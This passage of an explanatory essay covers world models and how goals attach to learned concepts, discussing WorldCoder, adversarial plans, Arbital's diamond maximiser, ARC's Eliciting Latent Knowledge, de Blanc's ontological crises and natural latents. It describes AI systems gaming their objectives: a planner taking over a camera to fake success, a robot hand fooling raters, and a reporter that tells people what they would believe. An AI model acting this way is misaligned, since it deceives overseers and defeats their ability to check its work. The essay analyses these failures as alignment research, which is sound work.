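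For the desk, such a program could consist of two rules: the magnet moves as commanded, and if it is on and over the clip, the clip moves too. A few observations could confirm these rules, whereas the counting learner needs thousands of trials to fill in its table. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, WorldCoder needed far less experience than ordinary deep reinforcement learning. But it handled only worlds without chance events, so it could not have represented the drags that fail one time in ten. It also received lists of objects instead of images, much as the desk learner received ready-made columns.

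The savings come from what the language model learned about likely rules from code and text that people wrote. Its training data probably included programs for Sokoban, although the agent also coped with a version that had added teleporters. This is close to inheriting a finished model, but the agent compares every program with its own observations, so it can reject rules from other environments that are false in its own. GPT-6 Astra did much the same when it wrote and checked simulations of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

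### A world model with no agent attached

Another advantage of a model written as a program is that people can read it. In *Research Agenda* (September 2025), an independent proposal on LessWrong, Thane Ruthenis wants to produce a readable model of the whole world with no agent attached. He hopes people could use it to work out, for example, how to enhance human intelligence or align AI systems without trusting a superintelligent agent.

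Ruthenis starts from how people understand complicated systems. To predict how a company will do, an economist can use the general state of the economy and ignore most other companies. Ruthenis thinks that the world has this layered structure, and that the shortest exact description of a large and varied body of data would have to use that structure. He would measure length in a language that people can read, such as Python. If the best description used unfamiliar concepts, it would have to define them, and he expects the shortest definitions to form a chain of small, understandable steps. He argues that an opaque neural network would make the description too long, because every parameter would add to the length.

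This argument has a loophole. A compressed file can include a short training program that rebuilds a network from the data as it decodes them, so the network's parameters add nothing to the file's length. NNCP, a text compressor by Fabrice Bellard, works this way. Ruthenis could reply that the world's true structure would give an even shorter description. It might, but no general method can find the shortest description to check this.

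*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* describes a small regress in his plan too. To learn a concept, a system needs many examples of it, but to recognise them as examples of the same thing, it needs the concept. A glider in the Game of Life is a pattern that travels across the grid, so a learner that watches a fixed group of cells sees it only briefly. Ruthenis says that a system must learn the concept and learn to recognise its examples at the same time, and that he has only preliminary ideas about how. The infants who watched the rod suggest a possible start. Parts that move together often belong to one object, and a learner can use this cue before it knows what the object is.

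Ruthenis's main safety concern is where the model would come from. A model this powerful would come from a very strong search, and he writes that the search must not develop its own aims for the world. He also worries that the model could contain simulations of dangerous agents. He is "cautiously optimistic" that an inert model is possible, but says he might curtail the agenda if this proves harder than he expects.

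The desk example supports his optimism up to a point. Counting outcomes produces a model, and we have no reason to think that counting involves any goal for the clip. But the more efficient methods choose their own experiments, or use a language model to write and test theories. If modeling the whole world in a reasonable time requires such a system, someone has to make that system safe first, even if the model it produces is inert.

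### The cost of starting without help

Zhou and colleagues trained DreamerV3's world model from scratch, without rewards, on the same recordings as DINO-WM, then used it to plan. In the maze, and in a world with two rooms and a door, every recording came from random actions, so the model learned without a pretrained network, text or a skilled operator. People wrote its learning procedure but did not build in any knowledge of walls or doors.

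| Task | DreamerV3, from scratch | DINO-WM, with borrowed vision |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 100% | 98% |
| Two rooms with a door | 100% | 96% |
| Two-joint arm | 64% | 92% |
| Push-T | 30% | 90% |

In the two simplest worlds, a general procedure and random experience were enough. A vision encoder pretrained elsewhere made a large difference once the planner had to control an arm or push a block precisely. LeWM later did very well on Push-T with an encoder trained from scratch, so some of that difference may be due to DreamerV3's design, which normally relies on rewards. But LeWM needed 20,000 expert recordings, and random actions would seldom push the block anywhere useful.

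A simple process can therefore start learning without an earlier capable learner, as evolution did and as DreamerV3 did in a maze. In richer worlds, inherited data and structure may save most of the effort. A person can learn from one sentence that magnets attract steel, while a learner without language, recordings or a teacher would first have to come across a magnet.

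## How can a goal refer to an object in a learned model?

Suppose a learner has watched the desk through a camera and learned a perfect transition table, with all 50 states and 150 rows. It had no column headings to copy, so it numbered the states in the order it encountered them. State 31 might be the one with the magnet in cell two, the clip in cell four and the switch off.

Now someone wants the clip in cell five. The clip is there in ten of the 50 states, one for each combination of the magnet's five positions and the switch's two settings. The planner can find the shortest route to any set of states, but the table doesn't mark which ten these are, and there are about 10 billion ways to choose ten states out of 50. If someone picks the wrong set, the planner will carry out the wrong task.

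Better predictions won't help, because swapping the numbers of two states throughout the model doesn't change a single forecast about the camera image.

### A photograph as the goal

The easiest way to specify the goal is to give an example. A person puts the clip in cell five by hand and photographs it. The encoder turns the photograph into a state number, and the planner finds a way to reach that state. Nobody has to know what the number stands for. V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM and LeWM are given goals the same way, but they look for a predicted code close to the photograph's instead of an exact match.

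Closeness in the code is useful only if it corresponds to closeness in the world. The planning theorem of Klindt and colleagues guarantees this when the code is an exact rotation of the true variables. The desk doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, but the earlier example of a code that holds a sum and a difference shows the idea. If m is the magnet's position and c the clip's, that code holds u = (m + c)/√2 and v = (m − c)/√2. If the photograph shows positions m* and c*, with codes u* and v*, then

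(u − u*)² + (v − v*)² = (m − m*)² + (c − c*)².

The two distances are equal, so the planner can work entirely in the code and never has to convert the goal back into positions.

This doesn't work for a goal that involves only the clip. Its cost is (c − c*)², and computing that from the code requires the formula c = (u − v)/√2, which depends on the rotation that LeJEPA's training doesn't determine. If a programmer assumed that u was the clip's position, the planner would accept any arrangement in which the two positions had the right sum. For example, it would give the magnet in cell five and the clip in cell one the same cost as the reverse.

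Specifying the goal with a photograph avoids the problem, but the photograph also specifies details that don't matter. When the magnet starts switched off in cell one and the clip starts in cell three, getting the clip to cell five takes about 5.4 actions. If the goal photograph also shows the magnet switched off in cell one, the planner needs five more actions to flip the switch and move the magnet back.

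In a realistic image, irrelevant details can outweigh the position of the clip. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) uses an encoder that describes an image as 256 patches with 1,280 numbers each. The standard cost is the average squared difference over all these numbers. Suppose a misplaced clip changes every number in two patches by 1, which adds 2/256, or about 0.008, to the cost. If a lamp has dimmed since the photograph was taken and shifted every number by 0.1, that adds 0.01, so the planner would reduce the cost more by fixing the light than by moving the clip.

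One remedy is to train a better cost on top of the same code, and another is to change the code. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) trains a code in which two images lie close together if they differ only in appearance that doesn't affect how the scene behaves, and proves a limit on how much such a difference can change the cost of a plan. But a clip's colour doesn't affect how the magnet drags it, so training does little to make the code keep colour, and someone who wanted the red clip in cell five would have trouble specifying that goal with a photograph.

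### Why a smaller distance may not mean progress

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that accurate prediction doesn't determine which of two goals is closer. Suppose one goal is 1 unit away along the first axis of the code and another is 2 units away along the second. If the encoder triples the first coordinate of every code and the predictor adjusts to match, every prediction stays as accurate as before. But the first goal is now 3 units away, so the second is closer.

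LeJEPA rules out this kind of stretching because it requires a variance of 1 in every direction. That argument applies most directly when the code has as many numbers as the world has variables. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) points out that practical codes have far more numbers, and that the Gaussian requirement then doesn't determine which part of the code carries the true variables. For Push-T, LeWM uses 192 numbers, although five would describe the pusher's position, the block's position and the block's angle.

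Even the true distance can mislead a planner that looks only a short way ahead. Suppose the magnet is in cell five, the clip is in cell three, and the photograph shows both in cell five. The magnet must first move away from its final position to fetch the clip. That step raises the distance from 2 to √5, about 2.24, so a planner that looks one step ahead will leave the magnet where it is. *Reinforced Planning* deals with this by training a critic, a second network that estimates how much work remains before the goal.

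A planner can also find actions whose predicted result matches the photograph when the real result doesn't. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) calls such actions adversarial plans, by analogy with images altered to make a network misclassify them. The paper reports tests of two common planning methods, including the one V-JEPA 2-AC uses, on published world models that plan in a learned code. In three test conditions, the rates of adversarial plans were 52%, 16% and 7%. When the actions were clipped to a fixed range, the rates were 37%, 16% and 1%. The models could not detect the adversarial plans.

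These rates reflect both prediction errors and weaknesses in the goal's code, so they don't show how much each contributes. A more accurate model should at least reduce the part caused by false predictions.

### Counting diamonds

Some failures would remain even with a perfect model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, isolates them with a thought experiment. The task is to write a program that uses unlimited computing power to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a convenient goal because it seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification* is the problem of linking such a goal to the right thing in a model whose ontology nobody knew in advance.

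AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that takes the agent's actions as input and predicts observations and rewards. It weights and discards programs as Solomonoff's predictor does, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose well later. Suppose two programs remain, with 0.8 and 0.2 of the total weight. The first predicts a reward of 1 for moving left and 0 for moving right, and the second predicts 0 for left and 3 for right. Moving left has an expected reward of 0.8 and moving right has 0.6, so AIXI moves left.

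AIXI maximizes a reward, which is a number it receives through its input channel. To make it pursue diamonds, a designer would have to replace the predicted reward with the number of diamonds that each program in its model predicts, and there is no general way to read this number from a program. The designer can interpret a program's output because its bits must match the bits from AIXI's camera. The steps that produce the output have no such fixed interpretation, since, as with Solomonoff's predictor, two programs can output the same bits while computing entirely different quantities.

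In an extreme example from Arbital, a program predicts the camera's bits by simulating another universe, where an advanced civilisation studies those bits and guesses what comes next. Counting real diamonds would then require finding the civilisation inside the program and decoding its thoughts, and would succeed only if the civilisation had worked out how many diamonds there were. A designer could make counting easy by allowing only programs that simulate atoms, but the goal would then depend on that physics being right.

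AIXI can predict pictures, so its reward could be based on pictures of diamonds instead of diamonds themselves. It would then produce those pictures by taking over the camera and showing it diamonds, because that is easier than filling the universe with diamonds.

The same thing would happen on the desk if the learner had a fourth action that slid a photograph of the finished task under the camera. Moving the clip takes about 5.4 actions and showing the photograph takes one, so a planner given a photograph as its goal would show the photograph instead of moving the clip. The model correctly predicts what the camera will record, so this isn't an adversarial plan in the earlier sense, and a better world model would make the trick more reliable. The planner can't do this on the original desk, because moving a magnet can't interfere with the camera. The risk therefore depends on what the system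 can do as well as on how someone states its goal.

### Teaching a goal with scores, words or labels

A person can also teach a goal by scoring examples. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system in which people judge videos of predicted outcomes, a network learns to predict their judgments, and a planner searches for actions with a high predicted score. The network can predict the score from the world model's latent state, as Dreamer 4 does with its rewards. Unlike a photograph, a score need not depend on the magnet's final position, as long as the examples include good scores for many positions.

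As with errors in a world model, the planner tends to pick plans that the predictor scores too highly, and comparing more plans makes this worse. Suppose the planner compares 800 plans at a time, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, and every plan's true score is 0.5. If the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest predicted score will average about 0.82, which is 0.32 too high, and the chosen plan will be no better than the others.

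People's judgments can also be wrong, and the predictor can learn those mistakes accurately. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people compared short videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. More videos from the same angle would have taught the predictor the same mistake.

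It is more convenient to specify the goal in language. A network trained on pictures and captions gives matching codes to a picture and its description, as the network trained on one child's recordings did with video frames and words. The planner can then search for a predicted future whose code matches the code for "a paperclip in cell five". If the world model predicts its own codes instead of images, connecting those codes with words requires training another network.

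Unlike a photograph, a sentence can leave out the magnet. But the planner will search for whatever matches the sentence best, which may not be what the speaker meant. When OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on an apple in 2021, the image network CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A planner that used CLIP's score might get a higher score by writing "paperclip" on the desk than by moving a paperclip. Current models are much better at reading images than CLIP was in 2021, but a single situation that they wrongly score as a good match can be enough to mislead a planner.

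Labels offer more control. A person marks some images "clip in cell five" and others "clip elsewhere", and a probe learns to tell them apart from the model's codes. With the numbered table, someone would have to label all 50 states, because a label on state 31 gives no information about state 32. A code with the right structure needs far fewer labels. If the code is an exact rotation of two true variables, three images with known clip positions are enough to find the formula for c, as long as their codes don't lie on one line.

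Training doesn't always produce such a code. When Klindt and colleagues trained an encoder on consecutive frames from the recordings of the two-joint arm, a linear probe recovered the shoulder angle fairly well (an R² of 0.71) but couldn't recover the wrist angle at all (−0.03). One could therefore use a linear probe to attach a goal to the shoulder but not to the wrist. The researchers also trained an encoder on ordinary photographs and used linear probes to predict nine annotated properties. The probes averaged 67.7% accuracy, compared with 55.5% from raw pixels.

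An accurate probe can still track the wrong object. Suppose all the labelled images come from an operator who drags the clip to cell five and leaves the magnet above it. A probe that reads the magnet's position will get every label right. The planner will then move the magnet from cell one to cell five in four actions and leave the clip behind. Labelling images where the two positions differ can fix this, but someone has to anticipate the confusion first.

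### Searching the model for the object

If people can read the model, they may be able to find the object without labelled images, by describing how it behaves and searching the model for a match. In the desk example, this works even with the numbered table, as long as the actions have names.

The clip slips only when the magnet is on, hangs over the clip and moves to another cell. In exactly one state, moving left has an uncertain result but moving right doesn't. This must be the state where the switched-on magnet is over the clip in cell five, because the magnet can't move further right. Switching the magnet off there gives a second state with the clip in cell five. Moving the switched-off magnet left through the other four cells gives four more, and switching it on in each gives the last four. A short program could find all ten states this way, whatever numbers the learner had given them.

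Arbital suggests the same approach for diamonds. Someone who understood the model's format could search for things made of six each of three kinds of part, each sharing parts with four others like it. This would find the carbon atoms in a diamond without anyone knowing the model's label for them. To make this search possible, Arbital proposes limiting the hypotheses to a language in which objects, categories and causes are explicit. The simplest accurate model might then already contain a category for diamond.

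The approach has two weaknesses. An explicit causal model can still hide everything important, since it could describe a computer that runs some other model. And a description can fit too many things. If the desk also held a steel staple that slipped off the magnet as often as the clip, the search would find two objects and couldn't tell which was the paperclip. Arbital recommends asking the programmers about such cases instead of pursuing a mixture of the possible meanings. (The machine then needs to know who its programmers are, which is another goal that has to refer to something in its model.)

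In another method, someone supplies many pictures of diamonds, and the machine searches its model for whatever caused them. The goal then refers to that cause, so a planner gains nothing by producing more pictures. For the desk, a person could label images from several cameras and readings from a scale under cell five. A photograph placed under one camera would affect only that camera, while the clip affects all the cameras and the scale, so the common cause of the labelled readings would be the clip.

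But every picture has many causes, including the light, the camera and the person who took it. If one person labelled all the examples, they also have that person's belief in common. "There is a clip in cell five" and "something made the person believe there is a clip in cell five" explain the labels equally well as long as the person is never wrong. Arbital also warns that a very advanced system might consider the possibility that distant superintelligences are simulating machines like itself, and those superintelligences could then influence what it takes to be the most probable cause of its observations.

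### Goals about things in a person's own model

People have the same difficulty specifying what they want, because their goals mostly concern latent variables in their own models of the world. A person who wants a paperclip in cell five cares about the clip's position, which they infer, rather than a particular pattern of light on the retina. To pursue that person's goal, a machine has to find what in its own model corresponds to the variable in the person's model. The AI researcher John Wentworth named this the *pointers problem* in 2020.

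The machine has to evaluate the person's goal using its own knowledge of where the clip is, which may be better than the person's. Someone who wants the clip in cell five wants it to actually be there, and would object to a trick that only made them believe it was, so making the person's estimate as high as possible doesn't solve the problem.

Sometimes a learned model may contain no object that matches the goal. Suppose someone wants the paperclip their grandmother gave them, and ten identical paperclips lie on the desk. A model trained to predict images doesn't need to track which clip came from whom, so the machine has to learn more about the world. Someone else might want the lucky paperclip. If luck doesn't exist, no accurate model will contain a lucky paperclip, and the machine would have to work out what the person would want if they stopped believing in luck, which it can't learn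 from more data about paperclips.

### What the model knows and what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about getting a model to report the information it has when people can't check the answer. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the building's devices, predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and the one with the best-looking video might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

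If the system can predict the video after the tampering, something in its calculations must reflect the tampering. ARC therefore wants to add a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, then rely on it in difficult ones.

The reporter could learn to answer in two ways. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. Suppose the predictor records what is at every point in space, while a person considers only whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's record and reports which of these places it falls in. A *human simulator* infers what a person would conclude from the predicted video.

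| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief openly takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes it and covers the lens with a picture of it | The diamond | No | Yes |

If people fully understand every training example, the two reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss. Any labelling mistakes favour the simulator. If people mislabel 10 out of 10,000 examples because the videos fooled them, the simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the translator matches only 9,990.

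Extra cameras would expose the simple trick in the table, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them. A sufficiently capable planner might find a way to fool all the cameras, and they think it's bad to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

Their argument doesn't show that training would actually produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would generalise honestly, since the predictor has already learned to interpret the scene. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method that has a plausible way to fail. For a designer who doesn't need that guarantee, it matters which reporter is easier to learn. A translator could be short if the predictor stores the diamond's position in a simple form, and very long if it doesn't. A human simulator has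 to imitate human reasoning, which is also complicated. Which reporter is easier to learn could therefore vary from one model to another.

The reporter doesn't have to answer every question. If a plan would grind the diamond into dust, there may be no clear answer to whether the diamond is still in the vault. The reporter could label such cases ambiguous, and the planner could choose a plan that leaves the diamond clearly intact.

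### Would a learned goal avoid the problem?

A commenter below Arbital's article considers the difficulty largely "an artifact of the toy example". The commenter argues that nobody would seriously try to build a useful machine by writing down a model of the world and marking the diamonds in it. A designer would instead have the machine learn what people mean from its observations, as it learns everything else, and the process that teaches it the word "diamond" would also connect the word to its model. The commenter adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached the same objection independently.

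The objection holds for much of the practical work. The ten-billion-to-one guess with the numbered table arises only because the table comes without words or examples. V-JEPA 2-AC used photographs as goals without anyone decoding its latent state. A current language model that accepts images can usually recognise a paperclip, although nobody wrote a definition for it. Such a model learned the word and the concept together, so a designer can use the word to find the concept.

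The objection has less force against the photograph trick. A learner that models the desk well can learn both "the clip is in cell five" and "the camera shows the clip in cell five", and ordinary examples fit both. A person can separate the two concepts by sliding a photograph under the camera and labelling the result "no". This works for any trick that someone has thought of and can recognise, but not for the cases that concern Christiano and colleagues, where the planner finds a trick that people would miss. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about the outside world is a real problem, but disputes that looking for diamonds in a hard-coded ontology is a good way to study it.

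Learning a concept is different from acquiring a goal. A person can know a great deal about paperclips without wanting any, and a machine can represent paperclips in detail without having a goal of making more. To have that goal, it also needs a way to represent an increase in paperclips caused by its own actions, and training has to make it choose actions on that basis.

Researchers disagree about how easily training would tie a goal to an object in a learned model. In a discussion of *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, one participant argues that an agent that already chooses plans mainly by how many diamonds they produce would refuse to adopt a goal that leads to fewer. That seems reasonable, but it assumes that training has already tied the agent's choices to real diamonds rather than to something that merely appeared alongside them.

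The same discussion distinguishes an AI that makes a little diamond from one that makes as much as possible. The second needs a more exact concept of what it is making. Getting one clip into cell five can be done in many ordinary ways, and most of them would count as success whether the goal was given by the photograph, the sentence or the labels. A planner can choose one of these and ignore the doubtful cases. A machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible would compare every situation it could bring about, including those that no example covered. If it had the concept that lumps paperclips together with staples, it would make whichever took fewer resources.

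## Does the goal survive when the model's concepts change?

A photograph, a probe or a search can attach a goal to a model in its current state. If the learner keeps learning, the model changes, and the goal can come to refer to something else without anyone noticing. Take the earlier code that holds u and v, the sum and difference of the magnet's and the clip's positions, each divided by √2. A programmer gives the planner the formula for the clip's position, (u − v)/√2, and tells it to bring this value to five. Later the encoder trains again from scratch and learns the same code with the sign of v reversed, which has the same LeJEPA loss. The programmer's formula now adds the old v instead of subtracting it, giving (u + v)/√2, the magnet's position. The planner will move the magnet to cell five and leave the clip where it is.

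In a system this small, the programmer can label a few images and fit the formula again. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, explains that the problem had not yet troubled computer scientists because fixing the system by hand was easier than automating the repair. A search that finds the clip by its behaviour copes better with such changes, because programmers can run it again on the new model. It fails only when the learner discovers that the world doesn't work the way the programmers assumed when they described that behaviour.

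In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it replaces its model with a better one in which its goal has no clear meaning. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model that may not include atoms at all.

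### An agent that believes only in atoms

A designer could try to prevent the crisis by never letting the agent change its ontology. Arbital explores this idea with the diamond maximiser. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They restrict AIXI to hypotheses in which the universe consists entirely of classical atoms. Each simulated atom has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The goal counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. A fixed rule converts the simulated light that reaches the agent's camera into predicted camera data.

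Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. No simple arrangement of classical atoms would produce them, and the agent can only consider universes made of classical atoms. But classical atoms can form a computer, and a computer can simulate quantum physics. The simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating a quantum world and controlling the camera.

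The diamonds that people can see would then be data in that computer's memory. They contain no type-6 atoms, so the agent doesn't count them as diamond and tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer. That universe doesn't exist, and it isn't obvious what the agent would do.

Arbital compares this agent to one that believes in quarks but doesn't care about anything made of them. The two behave identically. Suppose the second agent assigns a probability of 0.999999 to a universe of quarks, where its goal scores every outcome as zero, and 0.000001 to a universe of fundamental atoms that contains the giant computer. Turning a mountain of coal into diamond scores zero in both universes. The agent prefers an action that would add 1,000 diamonds outside the computer, because that action has an expected score of 0.001.

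Fixing the ontology kept the goal well defined but made it useless. A designer today would include quarks in the ontology, but people have known about quantum fields for only about a century, and something else may lie beneath them. Arbital recommends designs that don't assume we know the final physics, or at least a clear record that the design depends on that assumption.

Human goals have survived such discoveries. People wanted diamonds before they knew about carbon, and still wanted them after physicists found nuclei and quarks. The commenter who doubted the diamond example expects the same of a machine that learns its concepts. The machine could identify the programmers again under a new physical theory, using the same process by which it first learned what a programmer is, or its beliefs about them would adjust along with its physics.

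That is plausible for a model with several levels. In Arbital's example, an engineer describes an aeroplane by its wings when working on lift and by its atoms when working on the chemistry of the metal. If a goal refers to diamonds as hard, clear stones, a discovery about quarks changes only the level underneath. But Arbital also says that nobody had proposed a formal account of how an agent should reason with such a model, even with unlimited computing power. According to Arbital, problems are likely to arise long before any new discovery in physics, because a learner will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds much sooner.

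### A map from the new model to the old one

De Blanc proposes to translate the goal. In his setting, a model has a finite list of states, a table Tˣ of transition probabilities for each action x, and a table A with the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. A *utility function* U gives every old state a number for how desirable it is. A map φ converts each new state s into probabilities over the old states, and s receives their average utility:

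U′(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U(r), summed over the old states r.

The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend on how the states behave and not on their labels. He therefore adds a second map ψ from the old model to the new, so that either model can stand in for the other. (He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.) To predict the result of moving right in the new model, one converts the present state with φ, applies the old model's table, and converts the result back with ψ. The best pair of maps makes these roundabout predictions as accurate as possible, which means minimising

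Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P ln(P/Q), added up over the starting states. It is zero when the approximation Q equals the true distribution P, and it grows as Q gives less probability to what P predicts. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description. His printed formula has an extra factor in each, and the tables then have the wrong sizes to multiply.)

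De Blanc's test case resembles the desk without a clip. An agent believes it stands in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The table shows the best map from ten runs, with the translations of the right-end goal and of another goal that gives the four old cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 points.

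| New cell | Matching old cell | Goal: right end | Goal: 1 to 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The agent will walk to the real right end. The map isn't perfect, because four cells can't exactly represent five. From new cell 3, a move to the right should always lead to new cell 4. The roundabout prediction splits new cell 3 between old cells 2 and 3, moves both one step right, and converts back. It gives new cell 4 a probability of only 0.36, which adds −ln 0.36, or about 1.02, to the total.

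The last column shows a side effect. In the old corridor every step to the right was worth one point, but in the new one the two middle steps are worth half a point each. An agent with this goal would prefer a coin toss between cells 3 and 5, which averages 3.25 points, to a guaranteed cell 4, which is worth 3. With evenly spaced values, it would have no preference. Neither set of values is the correct translation, because the original goal didn't assign a value to a fifth cell.

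The method can also fail to give a unique answer. De Blanc's program stopped at several different maps that no small change could improve, so the result depended on where it started. More computing power might fix that, but it can't help when the new model contains a symmetry. Suppose the old desk model had one small steel object, and the new one has two, a clip and a staple, which look and move alike. Any map that links the old object to the clip has exactly the same score as the map with the clip and the staple exchanged. De Blanc's requirement that labels not matter guarantees this tie.

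De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. For the desk with ten distinguishable clips, a map between two models would have nearly 10¹⁶ entries. In a forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought it was premature to propose specific algorithms because changing ontologies raised so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. One argument for it is that it gives an infinite penalty to a translation that rules out something possible under the original model. But a different measure of distance could select a different map, and therefore a different goal.

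### When the facts don't decide

Carbon-14 has six protons, like ordinary carbon, but two more neutrons. It forms the same bonds, so it can take ordinary carbon's place in a diamond, but it is heavier and eventually decays into nitrogen. A diamond maximiser that has just learned about neutrons must decide whether carbon-14 counts towards its goal. It can know every physical fact about the atom and still have no answer, because its goal was defined in a model that treated all carbon atoms as identical.

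Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People can agree on which brain structures and mental abilities chimpanzees share with humans and still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees. Someone who redefines "person" in terms of those structures and abilities has decided how much to care, perhaps without meaning to.

De Blanc's method would also answer such questions correctly only by chance. Suppose the desk learner encounters its first plastic paperclip. The magnet doesn't move it, and being dragged by the magnet is all that paperclips do on the desk, so a map that preserves behaviour would treat the plastic clip as something else. That would be right for a person who wants clips to test the magnet, but wrong for one who wants them to hold papers together. The right translation depends on why the person wanted paperclips, and neither model contains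 that reason.

Pärnpuu divides these cases into types that he argues need different treatment. A change of *granularity* adds or removes detail, as when physicists found particles inside atoms. A change of *context* alters what something means while the detail stays the same, as when a pointing finger is harmless in one culture and an insult in another. He also describes a religious woman who helps the poor because of the Ten Commandments and then loses her faith. She may keep the goal and find a new reason for it, but translating her old goal state by state could not supply that reason.

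### Concepts that another learner must share

Translation would be easier if all good models of the same world had similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some concepts must carry over from one model to another. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may use different latent variables to explain them.

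Suppose the two parts are the pictures from a left and a right camera above the desk. A latent variable satisfies *mediation* if it accounts for everything the pictures have in common, so that someone who knows it learns nothing more about one picture from the other. It satisfies *redundancy* if it can be worked out from either picture alone. A *natural latent* satisfies both. If each picture shows clearly where the clip and the magnet are, and the pictures have nothing else in common, those two positions together form a natural latent.

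By the theorem, if Alice's latent variable is natural, it is a function of any variable Bob uses that also satisfies mediation. Suppose Bob's variable left cells four and five equally likely as the clip's position. By mediation, the two pictures would then be independent, so half the time the cameras would show the clip in different cells. The cameras never disagree about the cell, and Bob's predictions have to match that, so his variable must determine where the clip is.

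Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other mediating variable has this guarantee. Bob could use either the left or the right picture as his latent variable, because each trivially accounts for whatever the two pictures share. Alice's variable is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if she could compute it from either picture alone.

The conditions need only hold approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. The second batch leaves on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that same result.

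This helps with de Blanc's thermostat. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable portion gives nearly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion are almost useless for predicting those of a distant one. Temperature is therefore close to a natural latent. A quantum model that predicts those portions equally well, and accounts for what they have in common, must contain enough information to determine the temperature, even if it doesn't represent atoms. If the programmer had defined the goal in terms of temperature rather than the motion of atoms, they would have had a good chance of finding temperature again in the new model.

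A guarantee that a function exists is limited, because the function can be arbitrarily complicated. In the numbered desk table, the state number already determines the clip's cell, but the programmer still didn't know which states to choose. The theorem rules out a model that doesn't represent the clip, but someone still has to find where the model represents it. The theorem also requires the two learners to make the same predictions, whereas a machine may be useful precisely because it predicts better than people do. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a natural latent doesn't always exist. If only one camera can see a scratch on the clip, the scratch isn't redundant, and Bob's explanation of what the pictures share can leave it out.

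### Are neural networks converging?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose more broadly that as real networks grow and train on more data and tasks, their codes converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or text. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only the shadows of real things on a cave wall.

They give three reasons to expect this. Fewer codes work well for a thousand tasks than for ten, so training on more tasks leaves networks less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best available code, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which further narrows the choice of codes.

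They also have a mathematical argument for a *contrastive* learner, which gives matching codes to things that occur close together in time. At its optimum, the match between the codes of a and b is

ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + a constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If magnets and clips appear together four times as often as chance would predict, their match is ln 4, or about 1.39, plus the constant. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that each identifies the event. The probabilities are then the same for pictures and sentences, so a vision learner and a language learner arrive at the same matches. Huh and colleagues accept that real observations aren't like this. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a sentence about a clip fits a great many pictures.

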